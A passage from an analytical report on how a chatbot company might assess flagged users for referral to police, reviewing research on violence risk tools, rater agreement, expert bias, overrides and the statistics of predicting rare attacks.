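Ruth could accept all of Mei's factor ratings and still rate the danger as imminent. Supporters of formulas see this as the method's basic flaw. If Dawes is right that experts are bad at combining information, the method keeps the weakest part of human judgment, because it makes experts record the facts carefully but then lets them combine those facts freely.

Supporters have some evidence that the final judgment improves prediction. In the Israeli army, the intuitive judgments interviewers made after scoring improved predictions when combined with the average of the six scores. Palo Alto University's *Introduction to the Special Issue of the HCR-20 Version 3* summarises a study of the tool in which assessors' final ratings improved prediction beyond their ratings of individual factors. Their relevance ratings did not, which is a problem for a method that devotes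 a whole step to relevance. Both results come from raters who had met the person or had a proper file on them, whereas a reviewer with a chat log has much less to base a final judgment on.

Bias can also affect the factor ratings. Reddy and colleagues note that people who start with a suspicion tend to look for facts that confirm it. If Mei already believes the user is dangerous, she may rate violent attitudes as present because of a character's dialogue. A reviewer can even decide in the first minute and then fill in the form to match.

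A company could borrow a safeguard from the mediating assessments protocol and have different reviewers rate different factors, each seeing only the messages relevant to what they are rating. One reviewer might judge whether the role-play reads like a novel, without knowing about the timetable question. Someone would still have to read the whole conversation at the end, because the sequence of messages is what makes this case worrying.

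The company can also lock the factor ratings before anyone makes the final rating, require written reasons, and compare each final rating with a simple count of the factors. If the two almost always match, reviewers' judgment adds little and the company might as well use the count. If they often differ, the written reasons should show whether reviewers are responding to decisive facts, like Meehl's broken leg, or to a feeling about the user. A manager can check this without waiting for an attack, but can't tell from it whether reviewers were right to depart from the count.

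Some institutions already combine a score with judgment. In the Australian state of Victoria, prison staff first score the HCR-20's ten historical items from a woman's file and add them up, according to *Discriminative and predictive validity of risk assessment measures for women*. Only women who score at least 8 out of 20 go on to the full assessment, which includes an interview. The HCR-20's manual advised against this kind of summing for clinical decisions, but here the total only determines who gets the full assessment. A chatbot company could likewise use a score to choose which cases reviewers write scenarios for.

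## Do reviewers agree on the same case?

Mei rated the risk of imminent violence in the school timetable case as low. If another psychologist would have rated it as high from the same messages, what happens to the user depends on who was working that day. A company can find out how often reviewers disagree by having several of them rate the same files without conferring.

### Agreement on 980 cases out of 1,000

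Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 flagged cases. Each refers 20 users to the police, but only 10 users are on both lists.

| | Second reviewer refers | Second reviewer does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer refers | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First reviewer does not | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The reviewers agree on 980 cases, or 98%. That sounds excellent, but two people who each picked 20 cases at random would agree almost as often. They would both refer a case 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02) and both pass over it 96.04% of the time (0.98 × 0.98), which makes 96.08% in total. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is therefore:

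(0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.49

Almost all of the cases the reviewers agree on are easy dismissals, so they would still agree on 96% of cases even if their two lists had no user in common. Together they would refer 30 different users, with 10 on both lists. For the other 20, which reviewer opens the file determines whether the police visit.

Kappa also depends on how common referrals are. If each reviewer had referred 500 users and they still agreed on 98% of cases, kappa would be 0.96. Some researchers therefore prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is 0.98 for the table above. In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), three coders checked 250 chatbot replies about technology-facilitated abuse for bias. Their AC1 was 0.96, but their Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of raters, was 0.30. Such a gap usually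 means that nearly every item fell into one category. Because a company could accurately report either an AC1 of 0.98 or a kappa of 0.49 for the same two reviewers, it should also publish the count: of the 30 users referred by at least one reviewer, 10 were referred by both.

Researchers often measure agreement between ratings on a scale with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases rather than from raters or error. They conventionally call values below 0.40 poor and values above 0.75 excellent.

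### Judges and underwriters

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) defines noise as variation in judgments that should be identical. An organisation can measure it with a noise audit, in which its professionals judge the same cases separately. Wladawsky-Berger (2021) describes a 2015 audit in which 48 underwriters at a large insurance company read realistic case summaries and set premiums, as they did in their jobs. In Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*, Kahneman says that people generally expect two underwriters to differ by around 10%. The actual difference was 55%. Premiums of $725 and $1,275, for example, differ by 55% of their average.

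US judges differ by a similar amount when they sentence the same cases. *Noise*, Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book of the same name, reports a study in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half years.

David Labaree reposted Kahneman and Sibony (2021), *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, on his blog and points readers to a review that criticises their book for relying too heavily on single studies that are hard to replicate, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. People also have more room to disagree when setting premiums or prison terms than when choosing between dismissing, banning and referring. For a chatbot company, the more useful finding is that people in the insurance business had badly underestimated how much they disagreed. Two colleagues rarely decide the same case, so they have few chances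 to notice their disagreements.

A single audit also can't separate differences between reviewers from changes in one reviewer's mood. To measure the effect of mood, the company would have to give reviewers some of their old files again, with the names and details changed, and see whether they reached the same decisions.

### Agreement with a checklist

Structured tools should reduce these differences, since every assessor considers the same factors. Most results for the HCR-20 show good agreement. In *Multirater Reliability of the Historical, Clinical, and Risk Management-20*, 21 practising clinicians in Ontario rated three patients, and differences between the clinicians accounted for less than 3% of the variation in total scores and final risk ratings. However, the patients varied in risk, which makes high agreement easier to reach. The clinicians had the most trouble rating the risk management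 factors, which concern the future.

*The Interrater Reliability and Concurrent Validity of the HCR-20 Version 3* reports good to excellent agreement among specially trained evaluators in South Korea, including on their final ratings. Agreement was somewhat lower for the German translation, for which *Risk factors for violence among female forensic inpatients with schizophrenia* cites a median reliability of 0.65, with a range from 0.41 to 0.76.

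The best overview of TRAP-18 and similar tools is *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, by Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025). They found three studies of agreement between raters on TRAP-18, and agreement was high in all three. But in each study, the raters were researchers or experts in the field who scored extremists from publicly available information. In one study, that information left about half of the 18 items unscored in an average case, and a chat log would probably leave similar gaps.

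The clearest evidence about daily practice concerns another structured tool, the ERG22+, which the prison and probation service in England and Wales uses for people convicted of extremist offences. In *Inter-rater reliability of the Extremism Risk Guidelines 22+ (ERG 22+)*, Powis, Randhawa-Horne and colleagues (2019) tested the tool with two expert researchers and then with 33 practitioners trained to use it.

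| Tool | Raters | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCR-20 | 21 practising clinicians | 3 | Good to excellent |
| HCR-20 Version 3 (South Korea) | Teams of four trained evaluators | 80 | Good to excellent |
| TRAP-18 | Lead author and a graduate student | 58 | Kappa 0.76 |
| TRAP-18 | Two experts | 22 | Kappa 0.90 |
| TRAP-18 | Researchers | 20 | Alpha 0.95 |
| ERG22+ | Two researchers | 50 | Kappa 0.95 |
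| ERG22+ | 33 practitioners | 2 | Kappa 0.47 and 0.59 |

Some of the drop from 0.95 may come from the test's design. The researchers worked from files that an earlier assessor had organised, while the practitioners read only two cases, both invented by psychologists to be challenging. But De Beuf and colleagues, who studied a tool for adolescents in a Dutch secure youth facility, note that other research has also found lower agreement in routine practice. The Ontario clinicians' results show that a large drop isn't inevitable.

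The practitioners disagreed mostly on the part of the tool that covers the offender's intent. Their agreement ranged from 0.57 to 0.79 on engagement with extremism and capability to act, but from 0.14 to 0.29 on intent. Powis and colleagues think better training and clearer definitions would help, since the two researchers had agreed on the same items.

That result is discouraging for chatbot companies, because most of their hard cases are about intent. Two reviewers of the school timetable case could easily disagree about whether the user means to hurt anyone, even though both would agree that the user asked when lunch starts. A form with a box for intent doesn't remove that disagreement.

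### Who pays the assessor

Assessors can also differ because of whom they work for. The psychologist Daniel Murrie and colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders from the same four case files, and randomly assigned each expert to believe they were working for either the prosecution or the defence (Murrie and Boccaccini, *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, 2014). The experts used two established instruments, which Big Think identifies as Hare's Psychopathy Checklist and the Static-99R, a scale for predicting sexual reoffending.

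Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the prosecution's expert would give the higher score in about 73 of 100 randomly chosen pairs of opposing experts, whereas unbiased experts would split evenly. Because the experts were randomly assigned to sides, the difference can't be explained by lawyers hiring experts who already agree with them.

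The experts knew such bias existed but often didn't think it affected them. Murrie and Boccaccini later sent participants their scores. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, participants who were asked who was most vulnerable typically named people unlike themselves. A company therefore wouldn't learn much by asking its reviewers whether they feel pressure.

The experiment took place in an adversarial setting, where each side openly wants a particular answer. A chatbot company's interests are less clear. It may want few referrals, to avoid stories about spying on users, or many, to avoid being sued after an attack. Its preference could also change, as OpenAI's may have after Tumbler Ridge. On the other hand, the experts in the experiment expected only a fee for a small job, while a company's reviewers depend on their employer for their salaries.

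An ordinary noise audit would miss this kind of bias, because if all the reviewers lean the same way, they will agree with one another and the kappa will look fine. To detect it, the company would have to compare its reviewers' ratings with those of outside assessors who don't know which company the files come from.

### Clinicians and chatbot conversations

There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of whether reviewers agree on which flagged chatbot users to refer to the police. The closest evidence comes mostly from clinicians, and much of it concerns the quality of a chatbot's replies rather than the danger a user poses.

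*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) includes the task most like escalation. Fifty clinicians read written psychiatric cases, some of which involved a risk of harm to other people. For each case they read, they chose between routine care, an assessment within a week, an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and an immediate assessment. Each of the 112 cases received five to eight ratings.

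Two clinicians who rated the same case agreed 63% of the time, and kappa was 0.50. Kappa was almost the same in the example where two reviewers agreed on 98% of cases, because the clinicians regularly used four levels and so would agree by chance far less often than the reviewers.

The clinicians' ratings were rarely far apart. In 62 cases at least three-quarters of them chose the same level, and in another 48 all or all but one of the ratings fell on two neighbouring levels. Even a one-level difference can matter, though, because "immediately" might mean calling the police tonight, while "within 48 hours" leaves time for an investigator to read the whole account. The clinicians rated tidy summaries that a language model had written to support a particular level of urgency, so agreement on real chat logs could well be lower.

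For *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies involving serious mental health situations. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability. OpenAI did not publish kappa or the share of replies that clinicians judged undesirable. Kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54 if that share was half, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if it was a fifth, so the same percentages could mean moderate agreement or very little.

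Experts don't always agree even when they share a rubric. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies on eight factors, after a 90-minute session in which they practised and discussed their differences. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among those they disagreed on most.

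The psychiatrists disagreed partly about how clearly the chatbot had to state its limits. The strictest gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5, and said in an interview that a high grade required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. The most lenient was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts held coherent but incompatible views of good care, and that an average of their ratings reflects nobody's judgment. This seems right about their deeper differences, but a company could have settled this dispute by adding one sentence to the rubric.

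Other clinicians with a rubric agreed much more. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.77 among six clinicians, three of whom rated each of 90 simulated conversations. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an earlier round of the same project, in which clinicians' ratings matched only 48% of the time on how well the chatbot detected risk and 36% on whether it took appropriate action. The two rounds used different measures, so it is hard to say how much agreement improved.

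Reviewers using written criteria can also disagree about whether a criterion applies. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), three clinicians assessed chatbot conversations about adolescent mental health and reached an alpha of 0.55. The paper attributes the disagreement to real differences in judgment about when a criterion applies. A fixed rule for referrals could have the same problem. For example, under the rule "Refer any user who asks about a real school after violent role-play," two reviewers might disagree about whether a fist fight in the story counts as violent.

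Studies of content labelling have also found disagreement. Jafari and colleagues cite research in which expert labels often failed to settle disagreements among crowd workers. They also cite the DICES dataset, in which raters' demographic backgrounds predicted disagreement about what was safe. A company that hired reviewers from similar backgrounds might therefore record higher agreement without making better decisions.

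The most encouraging result comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which studied the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Three raters judged each message in a sample. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.61 overall, 0.79 on whether the user expressed violent thoughts and 0.86 on whether the user expressed suicidal thoughts. It was far lower on some vaguer questions, including 0.17 on whether the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user, and on two it was slightly below zero.

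The figures for violent and suicidal thoughts come from only 20 messages each. A language model had already marked half of them as positive, so the sample was far more balanced than a company's queue, and every rater was a co-author who knew the definitions well. The raters were also judging what a message expressed, which is easier than judging what its writer will do. Still, the result suggests that reviewers can agree on whether a threat is there, even if they then disagree about what it means. The study also shows why companies need people to check flags. When two of the researchers reviewed all 133 messages that the model had marked as violent thoughts, they upheld only 82.

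### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Agreement matters partly because it limits how well a rating can predict anything. In standard measurement theory, the correlation between a rating and an outcome can't exceed the square root of the rating's reliability. Jafari and colleagues put the overall reliability of a single psychiatrist at 0.27. One psychiatrist's ratings could therefore have correlated at most 0.52 with what happened to users, even if what the three psychiatrists were judging had perfectly determined it. At a reliability of 0.77, the limit rises to 0.88.

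High agreement sets no lower limit on accuracy. If reviewers all referred to the police every user who typed the word "knife", and only those users, they would have a kappa of 1, but many of the people they referred would only have been asking about cooking.

In the triage study, Weilnhammer and colleagues also gave the cases to 15 chatbots. The chatbots made 786 errors, and in 763 of them they rated the case as more urgent than it was. For cases that needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots chose the right level only about 20% of the time. A company that asked a second chatbot to check the first would often have got the same kind of mistake from both.

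A model can also be consistent without being right. In another part of the study, a language model sorted the chatbots' written advice by urgency three times, with nearly identical results each time (kappa of 0.99). Its ratings matched those of two human coders only about 82% of the time, roughly as often as the coders matched each other.

Reviewers can agree because they share a mistake. If a company trains all its reviewers to treat fiction as harmless, they will all wrongly dismiss the next attacker who claims to be writing a novel. Their decision will be worse than before the training, even though kappa, which measures their agreement, will have risen.

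Disagreement can be useful, though. *Interrater reliability of the violence risk assessment checklist for youth* cites a 2000 study by McNiel and colleagues, which found that psychiatric ward staff predicted violence better when they agreed with each other. Ward staff see their patients in person, so the finding may not apply to people reading chat logs. But a company could easily test whether it does by having two reviewers rate each serious case separately and sending the split decisions to an investigator. In the example at the start, that would mean 20 extra investigations for every 1,000 cases.

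## Which method predicts harm more accurately

Reviewers can agree with one another and still be wrong, so a company also needs to know which method predicts harm more accurately. For his 1954 book, Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared formulas with clinicians. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) report in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* that the formulas did about as well as the clinicians or better in all but one study. Grove and Meehl later counted that study as a tie.

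### Formulas against experts

The best-known review since then is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), in which Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In roughly half of the studies, the two were about equally accurate. Experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview, which many of them would most want to have.

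Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* summarises a second large review, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006). That review covered 67 studies and found a 13% advantage for formulas, rising to 17% for predictions of violent or criminal behaviour.

In about half of Grove and colleagues' studies, an organisation would have lost little accuracy by relying on its experts, so the results are less one-sided than supporters of formulas sometimes suggest. But a formula that is only as accurate as experts is still cheaper to run and gives the same answer every time, so equal accuracy is not enough to justify relying on expert judgment.

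Few of those studies were about violence, and the older research on violence has serious flaws. In 1981 John Monahan reviewed the five studies then available and estimated that clinicians' predictions of violence were right at most one time in three. This figure is a positive predictive value, which depends heavily on how common violence is, so it doesn't show that clinicians did worse than chance. Douglas Mossman reanalysed the early research in 1994 with a method that avoids this dependence and found that clinicians did modestly better than chance.

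Viljoen and colleagues examined nine reviews that had concluded that structured tools were better than unstructured judgment. None of the reviews had compared the two directly. Two-thirds of the underlying studies of unstructured judgment dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had a high risk of bias. In many of these studies, researchers hadn't asked clinicians for a prediction and had instead treated a decision, such as whether to release a prisoner, as one. But a parole board may hold a prisoner because his crime was terrible, even if it doubts that he would repeat it.

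The team then made the missing comparison. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2024) includes only the 31 studies that tested both methods, covering 45,673 judgments of risk. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgment did. The result held after the team allowed for weak studies, and it did not depend on the population or how the studies measured reoffending. This supports the older reviews' findings against unaided judgment with much better evidence.

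### How well the violence tools rank people

Researchers usually report the accuracy of these tools as the area under the curve, or AUC. Suppose a company scores seven flagged users and later learns that two of them attacked someone. The attackers had scored 6 and 3, and the harmless users had scored 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1. Pairing each attacker with each harmless user gives ten pairs. The attacker who scored 6 has the higher score in all five of their pairs, and the attacker who scored 3 does in two. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the attacker has the higher score, which here is 7 out of 10, or 0.70.

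The company still has to choose a cut-off, which does not affect the AUC of 0.70. If it acts on scores of 6 or more, it catches one of the two attackers and no harmless users. If it acts on scores of 3 or more, it catches both attackers but also three harmless users.

Real violence tools do about as well as this invented one. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined 73 samples with almost 25,000 people from 13 countries, followed for about four years on average. The tools designed to predict violence had a median AUC of 0.72. Their sensitivity was 92%, but their specificity was only 36%.

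Out of 100 people in the typical sample, about 32 would go on to commit violence. The tools would rate 29 of those 32 as moderate or high risk, but would give the same rating to about 44 of the 68 who would not become violent. About 60% of the 73 people rated moderate or high risk would therefore not become violent. The low ratings are more useful, since about nine in ten people who received one did not become violent. Fazel and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support using the tools as the sole basis for detention, sentencing or release.

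An AUC of 0.72 means that people who became violent scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than those who did not, if the scores follow a bell curve. In Murrie's experiment, believing that one side was paying them shifted forensic experts' scores by up to 0.85 standard deviations. The instruments were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that pressure from an employer could distort a score by as much as the difference a good tool finds between people who become violent and people who don't.

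The choice of tool makes little difference to accuracy. *The efficacy of violence prediction* (Yang, Wong and Coid, 2010) compared nine tools using 28 reports that had each tested more than one tool on the same people, which makes the comparison fairer. All nine predicted violence about equally well, and the review calls them "essentially interchangeable" for that purpose. One exception was the part of Hare's Psychopathy Checklist that covers traits such as superficial charm and lack of remorse, which predicted violence no better than chance among men. A cold tone in a user's messages may therefore be a poor reason to judge that user more dangerous.

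Accuracy has not risen much since. Weber, Schnyder and colleagues (2025), in *The key role of base rates*, reviewed 102 studies of four widely used instruments and found median AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71. They also distinguish discrimination, which the AUC measures, from calibration, which is whether predicted rates match real ones. A tool that predicts a 30% reoffending rate for people with a certain score is well calibrated if about 30% of them reoffend. A tool can rank people well and still be badly calibrated, for example because crime has fallen since its designers collected their data. A company that wanted to tell the police how likely an attack was would need a tool with good calibration as well as a good AUC.

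Even 0.7 may be too high. According to Palo Alto University, Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013) found that studies written or co-written by a tool's designer reported predictive validity about twice as high as independent studies did. None of the 25 studies by designers disclosed the conflict of interest. If a chatbot company publishes accuracy figures for its own checklist, readers will have good reason to wait for an independent test.

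### Scores against structured judgment

Fazel and colleagues detected no difference in predictive accuracy between tools that used a formula and tools that used structured professional judgment. If experts were as bad at combining information as Dawes thought, structured judgment should have been less accurate, because it lets assessors depart from the total score. Laura Guy's 2008 review of 113 studies found an AUC of 0.71 for structured judgment and 0.68 for actuarial tools. But Guy averaged each sample's total scores with its assessors' final ratings, which hides any difference between the two.

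Chevalier (2017), in *The Association Between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores*, compared assessors' final judgments with a plain sum of the factor ratings they had made beforehand. She collected 69 samples, with 10,871 people, and asked other researchers for unpublished figures to avoid relying on the results they had chosen to report. The final judgments had an average AUC of 0.701 and the sums 0.698. The difference was statistically significant in only eight samples.

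Chevalier also describes earlier reviews of single tools, which disagree with one another. O'Shea and colleagues (2013) studied how well the HCR-20 predicts aggression by hospital inpatients. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2009) studied predictions of sexual offending, including some made with the SVR-20, a structured tool. Both reported results in standard deviations, which the table converts to AUCs on the assumption that ratings follow a bell curve.

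| Review | Sum of the factors | Final judgment |
|---|---|---|
| O'Shea and colleagues: aggression in hospital | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Chevalier: 69 samples, several tools | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hanson and Morton-Bourgon: sexual offending | 0.68 | 0.63 |

One possible explanation is feedback. Hospital staff see their patients every day and soon learn if one of them hits somebody, while someone who assesses a sex offender may wait years for the outcome or never hear of it. That would fit Kahneman and Klein's account of when to trust intuition. The reviews covered different tools and different people, though, so feedback may explain little of the difference. If feedback is the reason, results for chatbot reviewers will probably be closer to the bottom row than the top.

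Chevalier's most interesting result is that, among people with the same total, those given a higher final rating had about twice the odds of later violence. The assessors had therefore noticed something the total didn't capture, even though their ratings were no more accurate overall. This could happen if the assessors added useful information and errors in roughly equal amounts. In that case, a company would do best to keep both numbers. It could send a case to an investigator if either number was high, and learn from the cases where they differed.

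Chevalier's assessors filled in the whole list of factors before making a judgment, so her results don't show that free discussion would do as well, or that structured judgment prevents more violence. Viljoen, Cochrane and Jonnson reviewed what happens after institutions adopt risk tools and found mixed results on violence and reoffending. Professionals did not consistently follow the tools or use them to plan how to manage a person's risk. The tools seemed to help more where institutions trained staff and gave them guidance on what to do with a rating.

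### Strangers who matched a commercial score

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published an experiment that also seemed to weaken the case for risk scores. They recruited people online with no special training, showed them short descriptions of real defendants, and asked whether each defendant would reoffend. The participants were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use.

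Nobody disputes the result, but it may reflect the conditions of the experiment more than people's skill. Viljoen and colleagues relay an objection by Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020) that each of Dressel and Farid's participants made 50 predictions and learned after each one whether it was correct. Probation officers and clinicians rarely get such feedback. Participants could use it to learn which details mattered and, perhaps more importantly, how often the defendants in the set reoffended. Nearly half did, so a participant who predicted reoffending about half the time was already close to the actual rate.

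Lin and colleagues ran a new version of an earlier experiment on predicting reoffending. People again did about as well as the risk score when they had feedback and similar cases, but clearly worse than the score without feedback. They also did worse when reoffending was as uncommon as violent crime usually is. More information about each defendant improved the formulas' predictions more than people's, much as the counsellors in Sarbin's 1943 study gained little from their interviews.

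A chatbot company's reviewers work under the conditions that made Lin's participants do badly. They get almost no feedback, harm is rare, and they may have thousands of messages to read. A company could train reviewers under Dressel and Farid's conditions by giving them old cases that investigators have since resolved and telling them the answer after each one. The mix of cases should be realistic, or reviewers will learn to expect danger too often.

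The experiment also suggests that COMPAS, a commercial product, may not use its extra information very well, since strangers with a few facts and a little practice could match it. Before buying a vendor's score for its users' risk of violence, a company should compare the score with a simple count of three or four obvious signs, and it shouldn't buy the score if the count predicts violence just as well.

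### What overrides do

Meehl's broken-leg argument gives a good reason to let staff override a score, but it doesn't show how often staff are right when they think they have found an exception. Studies of probation and parole tools suggest they are usually wrong.

*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) reviews 21 studies of eight risk assessment tools for adult and young offenders. Among offenders whose risk level staff had changed, the AUC was 0.674 before the override and 0.593 after it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the overrides removed nearly half of the score's advantage over chance for these offenders.

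*Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2021) cites a worse result from a study of 38,689 offenders, in which the score had an AUC of 0.740 and the override had an AUC of 0.456, slightly below chance. It also cites one study in which overrides improved accuracy, but staff there overrode only 19 people's scores.

Frechette and Lussier's data on 15,744 offenders in Quebec show how overrides go wrong. Correctional staff could raise or lower the risk level produced by a 43-item score. They did so in only 4.1% of cases, and about three-quarters of the changes were upwards. Most of these concerned people with low scores. Staff overrode 30% of the scores of low-scoring offenders convicted of a violent or sexual crime. The share rose to 54% for those who also seemed intimidating or controlling, and all of those changes were upwards.

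Staff raised the risk levels of people whose scores averaged 10.5 and lowered those of people whose scores averaged 19.6. This shrank or reversed the gap in risk level between low and high scorers. If the score was roughly right about who would reoffend, the overrides were bound to make the ranking worse.

A fair defence of the Quebec staff is that they may have been thinking about how bad a new offence would be, while the score predicts any reoffending, including theft and drug offences. A man with a low score and a conviction for rape may be unlikely to reoffend and still deserve close supervision. If staff override his low score and he doesn't reoffend, an AUC for reoffending counts the override as a mistake. Frechette and Lussier likewise think overrides stem from a perceived mismatch between what the score predicts and how staff want to manage the person.

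Chatbot reviewers would probably do the same. They would want to raise the list's rating for a user who describes a massacre in detail, but not for one who briefly mentions hitting his brother, even if the second user is far more likely to hurt someone. Separate ratings for likelihood and severity, like those in the HCR-20, would let reviewers raise the severity rating without distorting the likelihood rating.

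### When staff were right to resist the score

A study of child-welfare screening seems to contradict this. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. They see a computer-generated score that estimates the child's risk from county records. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

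The two findings are about different errors. The probation officers were correcting scores that worked as designed, while the screeners were resisting scores based on wrong facts. The screeners could also check a score against the caller's account, which the score did not use, and against the family's history, which they could look up themselves. When a family with a long record of serious reports got a low score, something was plainly wrong.

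The studies also measured different things. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined whether staff could tell a faulty score from a sound one, while the probation studies examined whether staff predicted reoffending better than the score did. The same people could easily pass the first test and fail the second, because someone can spot an obvious error in a score and still predict less accurately than the score does overall.

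This suggests that a company using a checklist could let reviewers correct any item, with the formula recalculating the total, but treat a change to the total itself as an exception that needs a stated reason. Suppose software scores the school timetable case and adds a point for "names a particular person as the target" because a character in the story is called Mr Harris. A reviewer who sees that he is invented and removes the point is doing what the Allegheny screeners did. A reviewer who leaves every item alone but raises the total because the user makes her uneasy is doing what the probation officers did. The company could then count how often each kind of change turned out to be right.

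The company would still have to allow for decisive facts that the list leaves out. But the Quebec figures suggest that staff who can freely change the total will mostly do so in cases that frighten them, so the company should allow only a few narrowly defined exceptions.

### From prisoners and patients to chatbot users

The numbers in these studies should not be applied to chatbot users. In Fazel and colleagues' typical sample, nearly a third of people went on to commit violence, and most studies followed people for years. A company reviewing flagged users is trying to predict a far rarer event and may have to decide within hours. The studies can also count a punch in a prison corridor as violence, whereas a company deciding on a referral is mainly worried about someone getting killed.

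The tools also depend on information that a company doesn't have. The score used in Quebec covers criminal history, work, family, friends and drug problems, and assessors can usually draw on court files and an interview. When Mei tried the HCR-20 on the school timetable case, she had to leave at least 18 of its 20 factors blank. If an instrument with the information available to assessors reaches an AUC of about 0.7, one that has only a few days of messages may well do worse. It could conceivably do better on some users, because people tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell a probation officer, but nobody has tested this.

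Police work is perhaps a closer comparison than prisons or hospitals, since officers often have to judge someone early and with little information. The evidence there is less encouraging, and *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage* (Ryland, Burghart and colleagues, 2025) concludes that it does not support the routine use of most existing tools. Some newer tools built on large data sets perform better, and their results are reported more openly, but a chatbot company lacks the outcome data to build one.

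The ranking of methods should carry over to AI misuse cases better than the numbers. Grove and colleagues found that formulas kept their advantage across different tasks, kinds of judges and levels of experience, and there is no obvious reason why this would not hold for people who read chat logs. Reviewers who work through a sensible list would therefore probably predict harm at least as well as reviewers who only talk a case over, and perhaps somewhat better. Whether the final decision comes from a formula or from structured judgment matters less, at least for accuracy.

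However, the tools that beat unaided judgment in these studies were mostly ones that researchers had already tested on people whose outcomes they knew. A list that a company's safety team writes quickly has not had that testing, even if it looks just like the HCR-20. Dawes's work on simple weights gives some reason to expect that such a list would work, but only if the team is right about whether each item raises or lowers the risk of harm.

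A company could compare its own methods by using investigators' findings, instead of attacks, as the outcome. Some reviewers would judge a set of cases freely, others would use the list on the same cases, and investigators who don't know either result would then sort the cases into worrying and harmless. With only 50 worrying and 50 harmless cases, an AUC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.10 either way, which is too wide to tell a good method from a mediocre one. With 500 of each, the margin falls to about 0.03. A large company probably flags enough users to reach that number, though investigating a thousand of them properly would be expensive.

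## What changes when the event is very rare

In a typical study of tools for predicting violence, nearly a third of the people went on to commit violence. But future attackers are so rare among flagged chatbot users that even an excellent method would mostly pick out harmless people.

### Eighteen attackers and ten thousand others

Suppose a company flags 1,000,000 accounts, and 20 of them belong to people who will carry out an attack if nobody steps in. Its method for identifying them has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. If scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.99, compared with roughly 0.7 for established tools for assessing violence risk.

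| | Future attackers | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named as dangerous | 18 | 10,000 | 10,018 |
| Passed over | 2 | 989,980 | 989,982 |
| Total | 20 | 999,980 | 1,000,000 |

The method finds 18 of the 20 attackers, but only 18 of the 10,018 people it flags are attackers, a positive predictive value of about 0.18%. At OpenAI's recent pace of just over 200 referrals a quarter, referring everyone on the list would take about 12 years.

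To reach a positive predictive value of 10%, the company would have to catch the 18 while wrongly naming only 162 people. That requires a specificity of about 99.98%, with about one-sixtieth as many false alarms.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A method's likelihood ratio is its sensitivity divided by its false alarm rate, here 0.90 / 0.01, or 90. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A flagged user starts with odds of 1 to 49,999 of being a future attacker, so a user identified by the method has odds of 90 to 49,999, which is again 0.18%. To reach a probability of 10%, the company would need a method with a likelihood ratio of about 5,600.

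A second round of review as accurate as the first would leave about 16 attackers and 100 harmless people, raising the positive predictive value to 14%, but only if the two rounds made unrelated mistakes. A novelist whose messages alarm the first reviewer will probably alarm the second too, because both are reading the same words. Facts from outside the chat, such as a police record, should help more than another reading.

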